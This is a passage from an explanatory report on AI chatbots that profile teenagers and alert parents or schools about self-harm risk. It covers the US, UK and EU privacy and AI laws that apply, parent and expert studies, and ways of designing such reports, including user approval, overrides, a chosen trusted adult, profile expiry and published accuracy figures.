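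HIPAA rarely applies to these profiles because it covers only health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that work for them. It would probably protect what a patient wrote to a chatbot her clinic gave her as part of her treatment, but it wouldn't protect the same words typed into ChatGPT at home. Records that a school nurse or counsellor keeps usually fall under FERPA instead.

### Britain's rule against secret monitoring

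If Dana lived in Britain, she would have a better claim to know what her mother could see. Britain's data protection regulator published the Children's Code in 2020 for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The code allows parental controls, but a service should explain them in words that suit the child's age and show the child an obvious sign while a parent is monitoring their activity.

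The code isn't a statute, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account. Meta's topic list seems to fit it fairly well, because the teenager can see the topics too. An occasional safety alert is a harder case. OpenAI's software checks the teenager's messages all year so that it can send that alert, though OpenAI could argue that a parent who hears nothing for a year isn't monitoring anyone. It would be safer to show the teenager that alerts are on.

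A teenager who sees a sign that she is being monitored may move to another account. Some parents would also rather watch secretly if they suspect that an adult is grooming their child. But secret monitoring works only until the child finds out, and Dutch research on snooping parents suggests that she may then tell them less.

The code also says services should switch profiling off by default for children, unless they have a compelling reason to use it and they protect the child from harm. Preventing suicide would be a compelling reason, but telling a parent that a child "tends to withdraw from people" probably wouldn't be.

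### What European law says about profiles

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and Britain has kept a similar one. The GDPR protects adults as well as children. Its definition of profiling covers automated processing that evaluates a person's health, behaviour or preferences, which includes using AI to build a psychological profile from someone's chats.

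Stricter rules apply to a profile that reveals something about mental health. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In that case, a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, "increasingly hopeless" may be health data even though Dana never mentioned an illness. The company would then need her explicit consent or one of a few other grounds, such as protecting the life of someone who can't legally or physically consent. That ground might justify an alert about a suicidal child, but it is very unlikely to justify a weekly report on the child's moods.

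The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. OpenAI and Meta have people review their alerts about self-harm, which probably keeps those alerts outside the rule. The rule would be more likely to apply to a school that let software assign pupils to long-term ability groups with no real human check.

Under the GDPR, Dana herself can ask for a copy of her profile and have mistakes corrected, although a parent may exercise these rights for a young child. American law gives most of these rights to her mother. They help a teenager whose profile is wrong, but only if she knows the profile exists.

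### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's main reasons are that the systems are unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that workers and pupils have much less power than the institutions watching them.

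This wouldn't make SchoolAI's "frustrated" label illegal in a French classroom, because the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The words a pupil chooses aren't biometric data.

The argument isn't quite settled, because the ban doesn't use the defined term or mention biometric data. A lawyer could argue that legislators meant to ban all inference of emotions in schools. The European Commission rejects this reading in its 2025 guidelines and puts the analysis of written text outside the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice could still decide otherwise.

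The Commission reads the ban as allowing software to infer that Dana is upset from the words "i'm too stupid for this", but not from how hard or fast she types. If she spoke to a school chatbot, it could infer her emotions from a transcript but not from the tremor in her voice. An employer could also use software to look for signs of burnout in workers' messages without breaking this ban, though the GDPR would still apply.

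It is strange to limit the ban to biometric data, since neither of the Act's reasons for it depends on such data. Pupils can't refuse a classroom chatbot any more than they can refuse a classroom camera, and software misreads jokes and stories as well as faces. But a ban that also covered text would make AI tutors worse by preventing them from detecting a pupil's frustration, and schools might have to rely on the safety exception every time a chatbot responded to a pupil in distress.

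The Act may regulate SchoolAI's other judgements more strictly than its mood labels. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate what pupils have learned or help decide what level of education they get, and it sets requirements for the accuracy and human oversight of such systems. Sorting a class into Excelling, Proficient and Growing could well qualify as high-risk.

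## How could reports be designed to do less harm?

A report would probably do less harm if users could read it first, correct it and choose who gets it, and if companies overrode their wishes only when someone was in serious danger. Most of these measures have a drawback, often that adults hear about fewer people in danger. Parents and experts largely agree that parents should hear about suicidal messages, but they disagree about many less serious matters.

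### What parents, experts and young people want

For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 Americans: five experts in a pilot, then eight parents and 13 experts. The experts had studied or worked in developmental psychology. All of them read extracts from real conversations between young people and characters on Character.AI, and discussed when an adult should step in.

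Both groups wanted parents to hear about suicidal messages. "I want a text right now so I can help my child," one parent said. The experts disagreed about the threshold. One thought any mention of suicide should lead to a report, as it would in counselling. Another would suggest a hotline after a passing mention and tell the parents only if the mentions became a pattern.

Many of the parents also wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying. The experts didn't think ordinary sadness or loneliness justified an alert. Parents tended to react to a single alarming message, whereas experts looked for recurring signs. A running record would suit the experts' way of judging danger, but they were more opposed than the parents to giving parents one. One expert said that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents. A company could satisfy the experts on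 both points by having its software look for patterns without showing parents the record.

The two groups agreed that a notice should explain what happened and advise the parent on how to talk about it, but leave out the raw transcript. ChatGPT's alerts give less context than this.

In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 12 invented chatbot exchanges to 24 parents with children aged 6 to 18. Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries; they could ask for more than one. Parents with older children asked for transcripts less often. The exchanges covered subjects such as getting round a school firewall or lying about one's age online, so the answers are a better guide to what parents want to know about mischief than about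 a crisis.

Neither study asked young people. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) describes conversations with 30 people aged 14 to 22. According to MindSite News' *More Teens Are Turning to AI for Emotional Support* (2026), they said they turned to AI partly because they felt nobody could use what they said against them later. Many also assumed their chats were private. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, found that privacy was the risk both teenagers and parents discussed least. This doesn't show that teenagers would accept reports, because those who think nobody is reading their chats have little reason to complain about privacy.

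Four of the 17 young adults in Liu and Ishfaq's study suggested ways for users to choose which chats to send to a therapist or another clinician. These were adults choosing to share with a professional, so a 14-year-old might feel differently about sharing with a parent or a school.

### Asking the user first

A chatbot could let users review a report before anyone else sees it. Suppose it shows Dana this draft: "Dana has been sleeping badly since her friends left her out of a group chat." She can edit it, send it to her school counsellor or delete it. This lets her correct mistakes and gives her little reason to feel tricked. But a user in danger can also refuse to send the report, or send a version that leaves out the danger.

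Alongside sends automatic alerts, but it also lets students choose whether to share summaries of their chats. Encouragingly, 41% of students chose to share their chat summary and goals with a school counsellor in the 2024–25 school year (Coffey, 2025, *Students' AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors*).

The 41% figure is weak evidence for approval as a general design, however. Alongside sells the app to schools and decided what to count. The figure covers only students who use the app, according to the company's press release, carried by K-12 Dive (2025). If 100 students in a school of 1,000 used it and 41 shared a summary, that would be about 4% of the school. Students who open an app their school provides may also be more willing to talk to school staff in the first place than those who confide in ChatGPT at night.

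The figure also doesn't show what students shared. Their most common concerns that year were sleep and balancing school with other activities. A student who sends his counsellor a plan for getting to bed earlier might never send one that mentions self-harm. Some of the students would have gone to the counsellor without the app.

A year later the figure was much lower, at one in four students who chatted, according to the *2026 Youth Wellness Report* (2026) from TimelyCare, the company Alongside has since joined. TimelyCare doesn't explain the drop. The app had grown a great deal, so newer users may have been less keen to share, or the company may have counted differently.

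Little independent evidence shows whether the app helps. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) found that distress fell among users who started out very distressed. But the study included only 20 such users after one month and 42 after three months, with no comparison group, and very distressed people often feel better later anyway. One of the researchers, Elsa Friis, was from Alongside. Ryan McBain, a health researcher at RAND, told KQED that a product marketed to millions of children should have to pass "actual rigorous trials".

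An approval screen may also protect users less than they think. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) describes a study in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some could then edit their transcripts freely before the researchers received them, and the number of identifying details rose by 2.6%. Others saw these details highlighted with suggested replacements, and they cut the number by 41.2%. Both groups felt about equally in control. If this result applies to reports too, Dana would need more than an "approve" button. The screen could, for example, label one sentence as naming a friend and another as the system's guess.

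### Overriding a refusal

Few parents would accept a system in which a suicidal child could block every alert. The narrowest exception would override the child's block only when danger is imminent. That rule is short enough for a teenager to remember, but it would miss people who get worse slowly. Imminence is also hard to judge from text, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

A somewhat broader rule could cover serious danger, including repeated self-harm. It would identify more people in danger, but reviewers would disagree more often about what counts, and users would find it harder to predict when they would lose their privacy.

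Having a trained person check each case should prevent many false alarms, but it takes time and money. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told KQED that a system like Alongside's will need more human review as it grows.

Reviewers could judge an alert better if they had more to read than the message that triggered it. When Alongside flags a chat, it alerts school staff and asks the student to complete a crisis assessment. During a Christmas break in Corsicana, Texas, Margie Boulware, a district official, saw an alert ten minutes after it arrived. By then the student had started the assessment and the principal had also seen the alert. Boulware contacted the local police chief, and the student spoke to a counsellor that afternoon. The response was fast, but it depended on school staff checking their phones over the holiday. It also involved the police, which some students would dread.

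### Who reads the report, and what they read

Letting a teenager name another adult would help most when the problem is at home. About one in nine of the severe issues TimelyCare counted in 2025–26 (161 of 1,373) involved abuse by an adult, though not necessarily a parent. Some of the parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed suggested alternatives, such as a trusted older sibling, a helpline or a school counsellor.

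The closest evidence on letting teenagers choose who gets an alert comes from a trial in which suicidal adolescents chose several supportive adults, subject to their parents' approval. An aunt who gets an alert can call or drive over, but she may not be able to consent to treatment or lock up medicine in the teenager's home. A teenager might also choose an adult who is exploiting her, so someone would have to check the choice. If an abusive parent does the checking, he can reject the only person who might help.

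Many teenagers may have no trusted adult to name. In Corsicana's survey, only 24% of students said they had one. KQED puts that six percentage points below the average in Alongside's national report, which implies an average of about 30%. But Coffey says the same report found that a majority had one, so the true share is unclear.

Quoting Dana in the report makes a wrong inference easier to spot, but it exposes more of what she said, and perhaps her friends' secrets.

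The best compromise may be to let Dana choose a sentence or two to share and to label anything the system inferred as a guess. If an emergency leaves no time to ask her, the alert could state only the danger. Several of the young adults in Liu and Ishfaq's study wanted to keep their own words when talking to other people. One objected to chatbots that call a relationship problem a "deal-breaker", and said, "let me decide that". Nobody seems to have tested whether parents respond better to a quotation, a summary or a bare warning.

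Dana should also see exactly what her mother sees, as teenagers already can with Meta's topic list. She could then prepare for the conversation and wouldn't have to wonder how much her mother knew. But a teenager who is hiding something serious would learn how to avoid detection. An advance warning might also make a user in crisis close the app, so in the most urgent cases a company might have to send the alert and tell the user at the same time.

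### Deleting and correcting a profile

A running profile needs an expiry date more than a single alert does, because old mistakes influence how the system interprets new messages. If the system deleted Dana's profile after 30 days, a bad week in October couldn't affect what her teacher read in March. But the system might also miss a problem that returns every few months.

Driscoll and colleagues also propose a time limit on parents' access. Privacy would be the default, and the family would record who can see what, why and for how long. After a worrying message, a parent could see more, with the child's knowledge, until the concern had passed. The researchers haven't tested this, and a frightened parent might never agree that the concern had passed.

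Expiry also can't remove copies that have already been sent, such as an email in a mother's inbox or a note in a counsellor's file. Some laws require companies to keep records, including the three-year rule in Adam's Law. Friis told KQED that Alongside must by law store chats that led to a crisis alert, and that parents can ask for them. A parent could therefore read the whole conversation after an alert, even if the student chose to share nothing.

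Letting users dispute an inference would help with plain mistakes. Dana could attach her English assignment, and the company could withdraw the alert and tell her mother why. The decision is harder when she only says that she isn't hopeless. She may be right, but people in danger also deny it, so a company shouldn't delete a serious warning just because the user objects. It could send her reply along with the warning and have a second reviewer look at both. For a trait such as "tends to withdraw from people", where delay puts nobody's life at risk, the company could remove the claim. No published trial seems to show how often users would win such disputes.

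### One conversation under three designs

Leo, an invented 14-year-old, is afraid of his father, whose account is linked to Leo's. At ten one night, Leo writes that his dad is "in one of his moods" and that he is staying in his room. Then he asks whether long sleeves would look odd in PE, because he doesn't want anyone to see his arms. He may be hiding cuts or bruises. The software flags the message as possible self-harm.

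| Design | Tuesday night | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alert to the linked parent | By 10:10, his father reads that Leo may be hurting himself. Leo finds out when his father comes to his door. | The school knows nothing unless his father calls. |
| Nothing goes out without Leo's approval | The chatbot offers to help him write to his school counsellor. He reads the draft and decides. | If he approved it, the counsellor reads it at 8:30. If he didn't, no adult knows. |
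| Chosen adult, trained reviewer and an override for serious danger | The chatbot asks about his arms and whether he is safe. A reviewer reads his answers and offers to contact his aunt, whom he named earlier. If he agrees, by 10:45 she reads a message that he has seen. | If he refused and the danger seems low, nobody in his life knows, but the chatbot asks again when he next writes. |

The automatic alert is the fastest option, but it goes to Leo's father, who learns about the self-harm without learning that Leo is afraid of him. The same alert might work very well in a kinder family.

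With the approval design, Leo's father learns nothing from the system. The draft should warn Leo that school counsellors in the United States generally have to report suspected abuse, so that he doesn't find this out from a social worker. The warning may stop him from sending the draft, which would leave him to face the problem alone that night.

The third design depends on a reviewer being available at ten at night, the boy being willing to answer questions, and his having an aunt his father hasn't blocked, so it may be harder to carry out than it looks on paper.

 

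If the danger were serious and Leo still refused, the reviewer would tell him first and then contact his aunt anyway, or the emergency services if his life were at risk. But if he had asked only about the sleeves and never mentioned his father, the reviewer would have had no reason to avoid the linked parent. A company could ask teenagers privately, when they link an account, whether there is anyone it shouldn't contact, though Leo might not answer truthfully if his father was beside him setting up the account.

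None of these designs helps if the software misses the hint. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often missed "breadcrumbs", or signs of a crisis scattered through a conversation. A chatbot that missed Leo's hint might give him advice about sportswear, and no adult would learn about the hint.

### What companies should publish

Outsiders would need at least five figures to judge a reporting system, broken down by age group and type of danger.

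| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent per 100,000 users | How often recipients hear from the system | The number rises if the company lowers its threshold |
| Share of alerts confirmed | Roughly how many are correct | Many recipients never reply, and some users deny a real danger |
| Known missed cases | The least number of people the system overlooked | A company that doesn't look will find few |
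| Outcomes | How many users got care, and how many faced punishment, violence or outing | Some would have got care without an alert |
| Use before and after launch | Whether people confide less | Users may have moved to another account or chatbot |

The share of alerts that a company reports as confirmed depends heavily on how it counts those that get no reply. Suppose it sends 1,000 alerts, hears back about 600 and confirms 300. It could advertise that half of its alerts are correct, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the other 400 were correct. It should publish how many alerts it sent, how many got a reply and how many were confirmed.

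Clinicians could look for missed cases by reading a random sample of conversations that the system didn't flag, as they did in the Ash audit. The sample would have to be large. If they read 3,000 conversations and found no missed cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or 1,000 in a million conversations. The audit would also invade the privacy of people the system had no reason to suspect, so the company should remove names and ask for consent where it can.

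TimelyCare publishes more than most companies, but not enough to judge its alerts. It reports 1,373 severe issues, including 518 cases of suicidal thoughts, but not false alarms, missed cases or what happened to those students afterwards. It mentions "confirmed crises", so somebody seems to be recording which alerts turn out to be right. It also cites a study in which students who used the app missed an average of 5.2 days of school, compared with 6.5 for other students. That difference may reflect well on the app, but it doesn't show how well the alerts work.
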